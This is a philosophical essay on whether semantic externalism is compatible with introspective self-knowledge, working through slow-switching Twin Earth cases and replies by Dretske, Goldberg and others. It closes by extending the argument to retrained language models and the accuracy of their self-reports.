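Dretske gave a fuller theory of knowledge in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. On this theory, a person knows that *p* if the information that *p* causes her to believe that *p*. A signal carries the information that *p* if *p* is certain given the signal but not without it. A doorbell's ring carries the information that somebody is at the door if nothing else could have caused it.

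Dretske measured information as engineers do. Learning which of two equally likely possibilities is actual provides one *bit*. In general, the information that a signal carries is the uncertainty there was before it minus the uncertainty that remains after it:

I = H(before) − H(after), where H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Suppose her captors' coin makes Sally's thought equally likely to be about water or twater. The uncertainty is then −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit. How the thought feels doesn't change the odds, so it removes none of this uncertainty. But if her belief about the thought gets its content from the thought, then whenever she believes that she is thinking about water, she is, so her belief carries the full bit of information.

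| Signal | Chance that the thought is about water (or that the object is a barn), given the signal | Information carried |
|---|---|---|
| How Sally's thought feels | 50% | 0 bits |
| Sally's belief that she is thinking about water | 100% | 1 bit |
| The same belief, if such beliefs were wrong 2% of the time | 98% | 0.86 bits |
| Henry's belief that he sees a barn, with as many façades as barns | 50% | 0 bits |

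Sally cannot tell from her belief which planet gave her the concept she is using, though her captors could if they knew the belief's content. On Dretske's theory this does not matter, because a signal can carry information that the person who has the signal cannot extract by inspecting it.

Dretske's theory also requires certainty. In the third row, the belief is right 98% of the time, which most reliabilists would accept, but on his theory it would not carry the information that she is thinking about water. A fallible inner mechanism like Larkin's would give Sally knowledge on this theory only if its occasional failures did not count as real possibilities at the time.

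Dretske also requires the information to *cause* the belief. An incompatibilist can object that the same process in Sally's brain would have produced her belief on either planet. The difference between the two liquids helps explain what she believes about her thought, but apparently not why she comes to believe anything about it. Gibbons could reply that the thought causes a belief with a particular content, and that the belief has this content because the thought does. Whether Sally knows what she is thinking then depends on whether a belief that inherits its content from a thought counts as an effect of that content.

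In "Externalism and Self-Knowledge", in Nuccetelli's *New Essays on Semantic Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2003), Dretske adds that a signal may carry a piece of information without carrying everything that follows from it, which he had neglected to point out in 1981. A gauge that reads 5 can carry the information that the pressure is 5, but not that the gauge is working properly and is not showing a pressure of 4 as 5. His definition allows for this if we treat it as already certain that the gauge works, because the reading then cannot make that more certain.

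Adam's position is like that of the gauge. Nobody moves people between planets, so it was already certain that he was not thinking about twater, and his belief about his thought adds no information on that point. For Sally, the traveller, the chance that she is not thinking about twater rises from one half to 1, so her belief also carries the one bit of information that closure requires. On this theory, then, closure fails for Adam but not for Sally.

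### Knowing what one thinks and knowing that one thinks it

In his 2003 paper, Dretske mainly aims to separate two things that introspection might tell us. He agrees that we have special authority about *what* we think, but denies that we have it about the fact *that* we think.

He illustrates this with an instrument that measures some quantity, Q, and whose pointer is at 5 on a scale labelled "Value of Q". If the instrument is broken, this reading may be wrong. He then adds a second label to the same scale, "Value that Q is represented as having". Under this label, the reading cannot be wrong, because pointing at 5 is how the instrument represents Q as being 5. But nothing about the instrument's physical state shows that it represents anything. An exact duplicate formed by chance out of cosmic dust would have no purpose, so on Dretske's view it would represent nothing, however its pointer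 moved.

Dretske thinks that people are in the same position. A woman can learn through introspection what she thinks, such as that there are cookies in the jar, but not that she thinks it. A three-year-old can tell us what she believes by saying that the dog is loose, before she understands what believing is. Dretske is tempted to say that he learned from his mother that he has a mind.

Many people told Dretske that it made no sense to say someone could know what she thinks without knowing that she thinks it. In *Knowing What You Think vs Knowing That You Think It*, he replies with a story about a telephone call. Harold rings Clyde to say that he is going on holiday. Unknown to Clyde, several practical jokers often ring him and imitate Harold perfectly, so Clyde cannot tell from the voice that the caller is Harold. Dretske says that Clyde still knows what Harold said, because he heard it.

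A critic may answer that Clyde knows only what *the caller* said. Dretske therefore changes the story so that Clyde traces the call to a telephone that only Harold could have used. Clyde now knows that the caller was Harold by tracing the call, and he knows what Harold said by listening. Dretske suggests that a person might similarly know by introspection what she thinks, and know in some other way that she thinks it. He offers the story to show that the view is intelligible, not that it is true.

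The distinction does not clearly help with twater. Suppose two identical gauges, one built to measure petrol and the other diesel, both point at 5 litres. The pointer's position shows whether there are 5 litres or 4, but not whether the fuel is petrol or diesel. What a gauge is for determines both whether it measures anything and which fuel it measures. By Dretske's own reasoning, then, introspection seems unable to reveal the difference between water and twater. He could answer that a petrol gauge's second label would be about petrol, and a diesel gauge's about diesel, so neither could be wrong about itself. But this repeats Burge's point about self-verifying judgements, and Sally still cannot tell which thought she has.

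The paper offers a milder alternative to denying closure. Dretske rejects a principle he considers much less plausible than closure, that a *way* of knowing something is also a way of knowing whatever one knows to follow from it. You can see that there is beer in the fridge, and it follows that there is a world outside your mind. But you cannot see that there is such a world, so if you know it, you know it in some other way.

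This point bears on Brueckner's premise 1, which is about what Sally can know from the armchair. Adam may know by introspection that he is thinking about water, and know that he is not thinking about twater because he has learned from ordinary experience that nobody carries people off to other planets in their sleep. Sally's experience would lead her to say the same about herself, and she would be wrong.

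## The traveller who is told: knowledge under acknowledged doubt

Suppose Sally's captors tell her that they have been moving her between two planets for years, that "water" refers to a different liquid on each, and that what she means by the word has come to match local usage after each long stay. Their evidence convinces her, but they don't say when they moved her or which planet she is on now.

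Burge's story of the traveller ended in much the same way. In a passage that Kraay quotes, Burge imagines telling her about the journeys after they have gone on for decades, and asking her when they took place. She cannot say, because she cannot tell the periods on Twin Earth from those at home by comparing her memories.

The news does not make Sally any worse at reporting her present thoughts. When she judges "I am thinking that water is wet", she still has the thought she ascribes to herself. But today, unlike yesterday, she has a reason to wonder which thought that is.

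### An argument without memory

Boghossian argued that if a traveller forgets nothing but cannot say later what he was thinking, he never knew it. The argument rests on what Boghossian called a platitude, that someone who knows something and later remembers everything he knew then still knows it. In Jackman's version, a man called Smith learns of his journeys but not their dates, so he cannot tell whether his "water" thoughts last year were about water or twater.

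Compatibilists have attacked every step of this argument. Brueckner pointed out that people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. A driver who knows there is a barn in the area may stop knowing it when he enters a district full of barn façades, though his memory is perfect. Ludlow argued that the content of a memory depends on where the person is when she recalls it. Someone who learned on Earth that people can drown in water would later remember on Twin Earth that people can drown in twater, which Ludlow thought just as useful. Burge held that memory normally preserves the original content, so Smith does know what he thought, even if he cannot compare it with what he thinks now.

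Sanford Goldberg argued that the traveller's difficulty does not depend on memory at all, because it arises within a single moment. He recast the argument in 1997 and defended the new version in *Word-Ambiguity, World-Switching, and Knowledge of Content* (1999). It relies on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the principle of knowing identification, which comes to this:

According to the principle of knowing identification, a thinker does not know the content of something she asserts or believes if she recognises several relevant interpretations of it and has no way to choose between them.

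Applied to Sally, the argument goes like this:

1. Sally says, "I am thinking that water is wet."
2. She recognises that her words may express a thought about either of two liquids. Both interpretations are relevant, because she really has lived on both planets.
3. Introspection gives her no way to choose between them, since the two thoughts would feel the same.
4. By the principle, she does not know by introspection what thought she is expressing.

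Sally can frame the two interpretations by asking whether she is thinking about the liquid in the glass in front of her or the liquid on the other planet. If she instead says "Perhaps it's water, perhaps it's twater", she is using the word she is unsure about. Naming the planets won't help either, because people on both call their own planet "Earth".

Step 2 was false until this morning. Sally took her word to have one meaning, so the principle did not apply to her. Nor does it apply to Adam, who has never left Earth and has no reason to think he has. Goldberg accepted that his argument therefore does not show that externalism is incompatible with introspective self-knowledge. It suggests only that if externalism is true, people can lose such knowledge by taking certain possibilities seriously.

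Goldberg's narrower conclusion lets him use a more plausible premise. The original argument required Sally to rule out every relevant alternative, including ones she had never heard of, whereas Goldberg's principle concerns only alternatives that the thinker herself accepts as live. Someone who thinks that Henry knows he is looking at a barn, despite façades he has no idea about, may well change her mind if Henry has read about the façades and can't check whether he is looking at one.

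### Brueckner's reply

Brueckner replied in 1999 that a traveller like Sally may still know today's thought, because she lacks only comparative knowledge of content, which many compatibilists had already given up. Goldberg answered that Sally is a special case because she has been informed. Even philosophers who say a knower can ignore irrelevant alternatives must require Sally to exclude this one, since it is relevant and she knows it is. Brueckner published a rebuttal in 2000, and Goldberg responded in the same issue of the journal.

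One way to judge the dispute is to ask what the news gives Sally reason to doubt. If Henry learns that nine out of ten things on his road that look like barns are façades, he should be only 10% confident that there is a barn in front of him.

Now suppose the captors describe their 25-month timetable to Sally but don't tell her what point in it she has reached. Her concept matches her surroundings 76% of the time, so she should be 76% confident when she points to her glass and says "That's water." But she need not be any less confident that "I am thinking that water is wet" is true, because she can see that it is true whichever liquid she is thinking about.

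Henry has reason to doubt whether his belief is true, while Sally has reason to doubt only which truth her judgement expresses. This favours Brueckner, because new information usually destroys knowledge by suggesting that a belief is false or was formed by an unreliable method, and Sally's information suggests neither.

An incompatibilist can reply that a person may know that a sentence is true without knowing what it means, as a tourist does when a trustworthy guide assures him that a certain Hungarian sentence is true. If Sally stands in the same relation to her own words, her certainty is worth very little. Compatibilists usually try to show that thinkers can always make correct and justified judgements about their present thoughts, and incompatibilists usually deny it. In *Externalism and authoritative knowledge of content*, Goldberg (2000) asked instead how much a person achieves by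 making such a judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that if Burge's self-verifying judgements were genuine self-knowledge, memory would be infallible in ways that it obviously is not.

Sally understands much more than the tourist does, however. He can conclude only that the Hungarian sentence is true, while she can conclude, on either interpretation, that she is thinking about a liquid, that it is not gin, and that it falls as rain and puts out fires.

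Her difficulties begin when she combines today's thought with older ones. In an example of Ludlow's that Kraay discusses, a traveller reasons that she is thinking that water is wet, that she thought the same thing some time ago, and that she has therefore thought it at least twice. If today's thought is about twater and the earlier one was about water, the reasoning only looks sound. Kraay sees no special problem for externalists here, since people make similar mistakes about what they see in the sky. Someone who has seen Hesperus in the evening and Phosphorus in the morning may conclude that she has seen two stars, when both are the planet Venus.

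Before she heard the news, Sally would have made Ludlow's mistake without hesitation. Now she can decline to count her thoughts until she knows more. She has given up beliefs about how her thoughts compare, but many of those beliefs were false, so in this respect the news has improved her position.

Goldberg's principle may also be too strong. Suppose a neighbour mentions to Sandra that Anja has an identical twin. Sandra watches the girl on the swing and thinks "That child is happy." She recognises that her thought may be about Anja or about Tanja, and she has no way to tell which. The principle seems to imply that she does not know what she is thinking. But she surely knows that she is thinking, of the child she is looking at, that the child is happy, even though she doesn't know which twin it is.

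A defender of the principle could say that Sandra's words have only one relevant interpretation, because "that child" means the child in view. Sally may be in a dry room when she thinks about water, with nothing in view to settle what she means. This difference makes the principle more plausible for thoughts that depend on a long history than for thoughts about something the thinker can see. Even so, it does not show that Sally fails to know that she is thinking that water is wet. She can make that judgement with understanding and complete justification, though she cannot answer a question about it that we would expect her to be able to answer.

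### Raising the standard

Both Goldberg's principle and the original argument require the look-alike interpretation to be relevant. Philosophers have applied tests of relevance to the traveller's circumstances, but contextualists about knowledge hold that relevance depends on the conversation, because the word "know" demands more evidence in some conversations than in others. Ordinarily, a person who looks out of the window can know that it is raining. If a sceptic asks how she can tell that she isn't dreaming, the standard rises, and it is no longer true to say that she knows. The two verdicts don't conflict, just as a boy can be called tall in his classroom and short at a basketball trial without contradiction.

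Hohwy (2002), in *Privileged Self–Knowledge and Externalism*, developed a contextualist account of self-knowledge. Suppose that on Monday Sally's husband asks what she is thinking, and she says that the water in the pool looks cold. Nobody has mentioned Twin Earth, so on an account of this kind he would be right to say that she knows her own thoughts. On Tuesday the captors tell the couple everything. To count as knowing what she is thinking, Sally must now rule out a thought about the other liquid, which she can't do. If her husband then says that she doesn't know what she is thinking, he would be right again. Hohwy accepts that contextualism requires us to rethink the privilege we associate with self-knowledge, but argues that it can limit the damage that externalism does.

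Contextualism handles Adam's case well. An evening spent reading about Twin Earth may leave him feeling that he cannot say what his thoughts are about. By breakfast he has stopped thinking about it, the standard for knowledge has dropped, and he knows that he wants water for his tea. Sally's doubt will not pass so easily, because what she has learned about her own life is still true, and still a reason for doubt, when the conversation turns to breakfast. A contextualist could add that evidence also makes an alternative relevant, whatever people are talking about. But then the evidence explains Sally's case, and the shifting standard adds little.

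For Goldberg, it matters whether the *thinker* recognises the two interpretations, but on the usual contextualist view, it matters what the people *talking about her* have in mind. Last week, when Sally suspected nothing, her captors could truly have said to each other that she did not know what she was thinking, while her husband truly said at home that she did.

It is also unclear which standard her judgement fails. If a higher standard means a smaller chance of error, "I am thinking that water is wet" meets every standard, because it has no chance of being false. It fails only if the higher standard requires her to tell her thought from the alternative, and the two sides disagree about whether knowledge ever requires that.

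Jackman (2015), in *Externalism, metasemantic contextualism, and self-knowledge*, applies contextualism to the contents of thoughts instead of to the word "know". He argues that externalists who make some plausible assumptions about self-knowledge should accept that context helps to determine content, and that this removes the problem of switching.

### Knowing what one thinks, for a purpose

Parent (2015), in *Externalism and "knowing what" one thinks*, distinguishes two things Sally might know: *that* she is thinking "water is wet", and *what* she is thinking. Parent argues that accounts like Burge's secure at most the first, while the argument from slow switching is about the second. He wants to secure knowledge that is "skeptic immune", meaning that a person would keep it even when sceptical possibilities are relevant.

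Parent's proposal draws on a book by Steven Boër and William Lycan, who held that knowing who someone is is relative to a purpose. A wedding guest who can see the bride's uncle across the room but has never heard his name may know who he is for the purpose of handing him a drink, but not for the purpose of writing to him. It would be pointless to insist that she either knows who he is or doesn't. Parent thinks the same is true of knowing what one thinks. He adds that one can know that one's thought is about water without knowing that water exists.

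Sally fails if her purpose is to tell a water thought from a twater thought. But if a sceptic challenges her to produce one truth that she knows for certain, she can offer "I am thinking that water is wet". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this may meet the challenge, because it is certain that her judgement is true even if its content is in question. For the purpose of answering the sceptic, she knows what she is thinking.

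This example may not show as much as Parent needs. If the tourist's guide had told him that the Hungarian sentence was true whenever anyone uttered it, he could have offered that sentence to the sceptic too, even though he has no idea what it means. Knowing *that* a sentence is true, without understanding it, seems enough to meet this challenge.

An example involving everyday purposes makes a better case. Sally is standing at the edge of the pool, and her husband asks why she doesn't jump in. She says she was thinking how cold the water looked. This explains her hesitation whichever liquid is in the pool. Suppose a doctor then tells her that one of the two liquids is damaging her kidneys, and asks whether that is the one she has been craving all morning. She cannot answer by introspection. She seems to know what she is thinking well enough to explain herself to her husband but not well enough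 to help the doctor.

Parent's proposal differs from contextualism about "know" because the doctor isn't asking Sally for stronger evidence that she craves water. Even if she were completely certain of that, her answer wouldn't help him.

### Before and after the news

Brueckner compared informed and uninformed travellers in a 1997 paper that Kraay discusses. His traveller loses the concept of chicory in one move and regains it in another. She then says, correctly, that she remembers thinking that chicory is bitter. If nobody has told her about the moves, her belief is justified, but Brueckner denies that it is knowledge, because the possibility that she has been switched is a relevant alternative. If somebody has told her, and she does not know which world she is in, he says that she lacks knowledge because her belief is no longer justified.

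That belief is about a past thought. Sally's self-verifying judgements about her present thoughts are true whether or not anyone has told her about the journeys, but being told gives her a reason to doubt which thoughts they are about. Mulnix would see this as confirming that externalists can offer only the kind of justification that further information could take away.

False information could have the same effect. Suppose practical jokers show Adam forged records and convince him that he has spent half his life on Twin Earth. His "water" thoughts have always been about water, and no look-alike thought was ever relevant for him. Goldberg's principle does not obviously cover him, since he cannot *recognise* a relevant interpretation that isn't there. But he has as much reason for doubt as Sally, and ignoring it would be just as unreasonable. If the news deprives Sally of knowledge by taking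 away her justification, the forgery does the same to Adam. His loss is in one way worse than hers, because his old belief that he had always meant the same thing by "water" was true.

Adam can recover by finding out that the records are forged. What Sally needs depends on how the journeys affected her concepts. If each new concept replaced the old one, she could learn what she is thinking about now from a log of her captors' journeys. A language model told that it had been retrained might similarly need a record of the training. If she has both concepts, she also has to know which memory or experience prompted the thought. Somebody who discovers that she has two cousins called Vinnie can often say which one she meant by remembering whether she was picturing the wedding or the party. Similarly, if Sally remembers that she was picturing a childhood swim, she could look up which planet she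 was on that summer.

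## The retrained model: does the argument carry over?

Slow switching between Earth and Twin Earth is only a thought experiment for people, but something like it may happen to language models. A language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust by training the program on examples. They can train it further at any time, producing a retrained variant. If a language model can think about chicory, further training might change which plant it thinks about when it uses the word "chicory", while the sentences it writes about its own thoughts stay the same.

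No philosopher seems to have published this application of the discrimination argument, so the version below has not faced published criticism. The application also depends on whether language models mean anything at all, which is already debated in the literature.

### What one has to grant

The argument applies to a model only if the model has internal states whose content depends partly on something outside its weights.

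In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein look for content in a model's activations, the temporary patterns of numbers that arise inside it as it processes a text. Their main example is Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. Li and colleagues also trained a separate program, called a probe, to work out from the activations alone whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

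This result alone might show only that the probe could recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the board from it. So the researchers altered the activations that seemed to represent a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude from this and similar work that language models represent the world. They leave open whether models also have beliefs and desires, which would require stable dispositions to act. The discrimination argument doesn't depend on the answer, because "thinking" in Burge's sense requires only having a content in mind.

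A model's internal workings cannot fully determine what its states are about. As Goldstein and Levinstein accept, several different sets of things in the world could stand in the same pattern of relations. Externalists say that history determines the rest. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine a student, Luke, who knows of the mathematician Peano only from one sentence, which says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact Gödel proved it. Luke's substantive beliefs about Peano are true of Gödel instead, but when he repeats the sentence he says something false about Peano, because the history of his word leads back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not be saying anything about anyone.

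A model that has read the same sentence has also met only a string of letters, but the string has a history of use. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough for the model's word "Peano" to refer to Peano. They do not claim to have settled the question, which they think depends on whether a model can belong to a linguistic community. Their argument, like Putnam's, is about words, so applying it to a model's thoughts takes a further step like the one Burge took with Adam.

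In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) hold that an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and has acquired, through learning or selection, the function of doing so. A model can get the information through other people, as most of us do about enriched uranium. The function is harder to find, because a model that learns only to predict the next word seems to have functions concerning words rather than the world. But developers often then reward the model for answers that people judge to be true. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that success then depends on how the world is, which gives the model's states a function concerning the world. If they are right, further training changes one of the things that determine the content of those states.

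Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, also defend an externalist account, though they think existing theories are modelled too closely on human beings. They go much further in a more recent book. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their thesis that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, defends the weaker claim that models may refer in a derivative way, through the language they learned from us. But Rhee says a chain of past uses doesn't explain how a model distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas, and that explaining this requires an account of how the model organises what it has learned.

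Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject all of this in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. If someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention settles whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can mean a car's luggage space in Britain, and the speaker's intention determines which variety of English she is speaking. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models have no such intentions, so their outputs mean nothing, although we read a meaning into them. One reason they give is that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers for both kinds of bat.

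That is true only of the first step. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that a model then updates the numbers for each word based on the words before it, so "bat" can have one encoding after "cricket" and another after "a cave full of". This doesn't show that the model intends anything. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only an implicit intention, which they think depends on which internal representation explains the speaker's words. Researchers look for representations that explain a model's outputs in experiments like the one on Othello-GPT, so it is hard to rule out such intentions in advance.

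If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a model has no thoughts of the relevant kind to know. The argument also does not apply if meaning is entirely internal. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such view, distributional semantics, on which a word's meaning depends on its relationships with other words. Two models with the same weights would then mean the same thing by "water", even if the lakes around them held different liquids. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, takes a middle position. If externalism is true, he expects a model's attitudes to depend on its environment as well as its computations, so a researcher could not determine them from the computations alone. But he thinks that mental states also have narrow content, and that for many purposes researchers could interpret "water" as something like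 "the clear liquid around here".

### Three ways to change what a word is about

Suppose, then, that a model has states with content and that externalism is true of them. Write *s* for the internal representation that the model uses for a word, *h* for the history of the word in the texts and people it learned from, and *c* for the resulting content:

*c* = *f*(*s*, *h*)

Content can change because *h* changes, because *s* changes, or because both do.

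Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a case in which only *h* differs. They imagine a community that speaks English\*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would plausibly end up with exactly the same weights and outputs as a model trained on ours. They take this to show that models are not sensitive to meaning. An externalist can instead conclude that the two models, like Adam and his counterpart on Twin Earth, are alike inside but are thinking about different things.

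It matters that the English\* model learned its words from people who speak English\*. If a company only offers an American model to British customers, the model is more like someone on her first morning on Twin Earth. Jackman argues that an American's concept of chicory does not change merely because she is in England and would accept correction from the people there. It might change if she had a great many conversations about chicory there and no further ones at home. A model with fixed weights cannot build up such a history unless somebody adds a memory, because it otherwise keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. It could go on meaning the American plant through years of British conversations, unless what it means depends on the people it is talking to now.

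Developers can also train a model further on texts in which the word refers to something else. This changes *h*, and it will usually change *s* at least slightly, because training adjusts the weights.

Finally, further training may change mainly *s*. Suppose developers reward a model for calling every bitter salad leaf "chicory", though everyone else uses the word as before. The model may have acquired a broader concept, or it may now be making mistakes about chicory. Burge's arthritis patient had the ordinary concept despite misusing the word, and an externalist who relies on the word's history can say the same about the model. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the new rewards may have given the representation a new function, which would have changed its content.

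| What changes | Internal representation | History of the word | Closest human case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another community produces the same weights | Same | Different | Adam and his counterpart |
| Developers train the model on text where the word has another referent | Slightly different, or more | Different | Sally after a long stay |
| Developers train the model to use the word differently | Different | Much the same | The arthritis patient, if he had picked up his odd usage late in life |

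The argument can still apply to a retrained model, although only identical weights match the Twin Earth case exactly. Sally changes inside too, since after two years on Twin Earth she has two years of new memories. Premise 2 requires only that she cannot tell by introspection which liquid she is thinking about, and most of the changes inside her do not help her tell.

For models with identical weights, premise 2 is certainly true. Given the same text, they carry out the same calculations, so nothing that either could report would distinguish them. But premise 3, which says that the alternative is relevant, is hard to defend, since nobody speaks English\*. Developers do retrain models, so a retrained variant may well be a relevant alternative, but premise 2 is then in doubt, because the variant differs internally and might be able to report the difference. An incompatibilist needs an example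 in which both premises are true.

### Chicory and endive

The two salad greens may provide one. In Britain, "chicory" usually means a tight, pale head of leaves and "endive" a loose, curly one, while Americans tend to use the names the other way round. (Ludlow's own example paired "chicory" with "arugula", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, which substitutes "endive" as the word that actually trades places with it.)

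Imagine a model that learned English entirely from American texts, including 9,000 passages about chicory. When it writes "Chicory is bitter", it is thinking about the curly plant. Its developers then train it on British texts, in which "chicory" refers to the pale plant. How many British passages would it take to change what the model is thinking about?

Cappelen and Dever propose a principle that might answer this, which is that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. If we measure dominance by counting passages, then after 1,000 British passages the curly plant is still dominant, as the source of 90% of the model's information about "chicory". The pale plant becomes dominant at the 9,001st British passage. It would be strange if the model's thoughts changed their subject at that point, since that passage might have barely changed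 the weights. Counting may also be the wrong measure, because passages late in training could affect the model more than earlier ones.

There may be no dominant source. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of "Muhammad", a name millions of people share. Either nobody is the dominant source of what a model has learned under that name, or a famous boxer is, and the model would be referring to the boxer when it told another Muhammad his credit score. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, and that this could make its reference quite indeterminate. They add that the same is true of people on a smaller scale. Jackman likewise thinks that "chicory" would probably become indeterminate for someone who kept moving between England and America.

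Real models are unlikely to begin with purely American concepts. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) examined six collections of text used for initial training and 21 used for later training, and found that all of them favoured American English. But such a collection can still include plenty of British recipes. A typical model has therefore probably been trained on both uses of "chicory" from the start, which makes it closer to a traveller with two concepts, or a blurred one, than to one whose old concept was replaced by a new one. The purely American model is easier to think about, as the traveller with only one concept at a time was.

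Whether the retrained model can tell that its concept has changed depends on what the British passages contain. Suppose many of them are recipes for wrapping pale heads of chicory in ham. If asked, the retrained model will describe chicory as pale and tightly packed, whereas the original would have described it as curly. The retrained model may have no record of its earlier answers, so it may be unable to *compare* its thoughts. But premise 2 is false of it, as it would be of Sally if twater were pink, because the model would have described the leaves differently if it had been thinking about the other plant.

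Suppose instead that every passage, American and British, contains only claims that are true of both plants: that chicory is bitter, that it belongs to the daisy family, that it goes well with walnuts. The model then makes the same claims about chicory before and after the British training. Any differences in its weights are unrelated to the leaves' appearance, which it never learned about. The model is like a diner who cannot tell the two plants apart, and premise 2 seems true of it. Training data this uninformative would be very unusual, though it is possible for a rare word.

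### Trying the replies on the model

Warfield replied that look-alike thoughts are irrelevant for people who stay in their home environment. This reply is weaker for models, because developers retrain them often, but the existence of a retrained variant isn't enough to make its thoughts relevant alternatives for the original. Suppose a company keeps both versions running and sends each question to one of them at random. If the variant is a separate thinker, then whenever it receives the question, the original isn't thinking at all, about the pale plant or anything else.

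The alternative is clearly relevant if the retrained model would be the same thinker and the developers could easily have chosen differently. Suppose they tossed a coin last month to decide whether to add the British texts, and the toss went against adding them. The model is then in the same position as Adam when his captors' coin kept him on Earth. It has only ever learned American English, but it could easily have been thinking about the other plant today. This is true only of words that the British texts use differently, so the coin toss does not threaten the model's knowledge that it is thinking about walnuts.

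The system's users face a related question. If the company sends 30% of questions to the variant, a customer who reads "add some chicory" should be only 70% confident that the recipe calls for the curly plant. The company can learn from its records which plant the model was thinking about, without looking inside the model, just as Sally's captors know what she is thinking about. Looking inside might not help, since in the case of English and English\* a researcher with a complete copy of the weights would still lack the fact that matters.

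Gibbons replied that a belief about a thought inherits its content from the thought. Something similar could happen in a model that writes "I am thinking that chicory is bitter". As the model produces each word, it can draw on its encodings of earlier words. If its report uses the same representation of chicory that was used in the thought, the report is about the same plant as the thought, whichever plant that is. The model would be right about its thought both before and after retraining, without noticing any change. On Gibbons's view, that would be enough for it to know what it was thinking, as it is for Sally.

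We can assume that a person who sincerely judges "I am thinking that chicory is bitter" has that thought, but we can't assume the same of a model that writes the sentence. A short program could print it without thinking about anything, and a language model might produce it because similar sentences were common in its training. The sentence is self-verifying only if writing it involves having the thought, so Burge's guarantee applies to a model only if its reports about itself are connected to its states in the right way. That connection is part of what we mean by a person's judgement about their own thought, but researchers have to find out whether it exists in a model.

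Finally, suppose someone tells the model that it has been trained further and that its word "chicory" may now refer to a different plant. If the model accepts this, it recognises two interpretations of its own word, and if its training was uninformative, it cannot choose between them. By Goldberg's principle, it then does not know what it is thinking. But if the developers also say that the later texts were British and greatly outnumbered the American ones, the model can work out that it is probably thinking about whichever plant the British call "chicory".

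But a message may change which concept a model has, whereas the captors' news about Sally's journeys did not change which liquid she was thinking about. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can acquire new functions from the text in front of it, which last only as long as the conversation. If a user writes "In this conversation, use 'chicory' as the British do", the instruction may make the model's word refer to the pale plant. The instruction could then give the model the concept it seems to describe.

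The instruction might also change only what the model says about itself. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* found that prompts explicitly asking for British English shifted the models' preferences but did not consistently remove the American default. The study was about dialect in general and did not test which plant a word refers to. Still, given that result, it is easy to imagine a model that agrees to use "chicory" in the British sense and then recommends the curly leaves.

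### A self-report that lags behind

The reverse failure, in which a model's state changes but its account of that state stays the same, would matter more. Suppose the original model could correctly say, "By 'chicory' I mean the curly plant." The developers then train it on British recipes, and it begins to treat chicory as pale and tightly packed whenever it plans a meal or writes a shopping list. But the training includes nothing about what the model means by its words, and when someone asks, it still says it means the curly plant.

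A report of this kind can lag because it *describes* the content of a thought, whereas "I am thinking that chicory is bitter" only repeats the word. In the earlier notation, a judgement is self-verifying if J(*c*) guarantees T(*c*). Let *c*₀ be the old content and *c*₁ the new one. The lagging model thinks with *c*₁ but ascribes *c*₀ to itself, so J(*c*₀) is true and T(*c*₀) is false. Gibbons's account rules this out as long as the report gets its content from the thought, but Larkin's allows it because the inner mechanism could fail. In a model with fixed weights, the mistake could last until the next training run.

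A researcher could look for the lag by comparing a model's choices with its answers about which plant it means. Suppose she gives the model 100 tasks that require choosing between the two plants, such as matching a recipe to a photograph, and asks it that question 100 times in different ways. The numbers below are invented.

| Model | Tasks in which it treats chicory as the curly plant | Answers in which it says it means the curly plant |
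|---|---|---|
| Before the British training | 95 | 95 |
| After it, with a report that keeps up | 10 | 10 |
| After it, with a report that lags | 10 | 80 |
| Never retrained, but told that it now uses British English | 95 | 10 |

The gap in the third row is 70 points, and anyone who relied on the model's answers would mispredict its behavior. The fourth row shows the mistake a misleading instruction could produce.

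This test would find nothing if the model had learned only things that are true of both plants, because no task would reveal which one it had in mind. Nor would it find a difference between the English model and the English\* model. The discrimination argument is most convincing in these cases, but in them the model is unlikely to mislead anyone about what it will do. A lagging report requires a difference in how the model works, and a better report could have mentioned that difference. So for people who want to rely on what models say about themselves, whether a model's reports depend on its current states at all matters more than whether it could distinguish its thoughts from those of a perfect look-alike.

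*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring this. The researchers added invented words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, starting each with the encoding of an ordinary word such as "accurate" or "single". They then used 2,100 examples to adjust only the new word's encoding, leaving the model's existing weights unchanged. In each example, a request for an answer of the new kind was followed by such an answer, which might be very short or flattering. None of the examples explained what the word meant. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model to explain it.

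To check an explanation, they replaced the word with it in a request and measured how much of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the examples this closed. Across seven words, the words themselves closed 92% of the gap on average, and the model's longer explanations closed 83%. The part of the model that produces explanations had received no new training, yet its explanations mostly fitted the new encodings. We would expect this if a report about a word draws on the model's current representation of it.

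For one invented word, the model's explanation captured only part of what it had learned to do. The researchers had trained the model on answers in which 9.0% of all words were "like", compared with 0.3% in its ordinary answers. The invented word raised the share to about 9.3%, closing 103% of the gap, but the model's explanation raised it to only about 3.1%, closing 32%.

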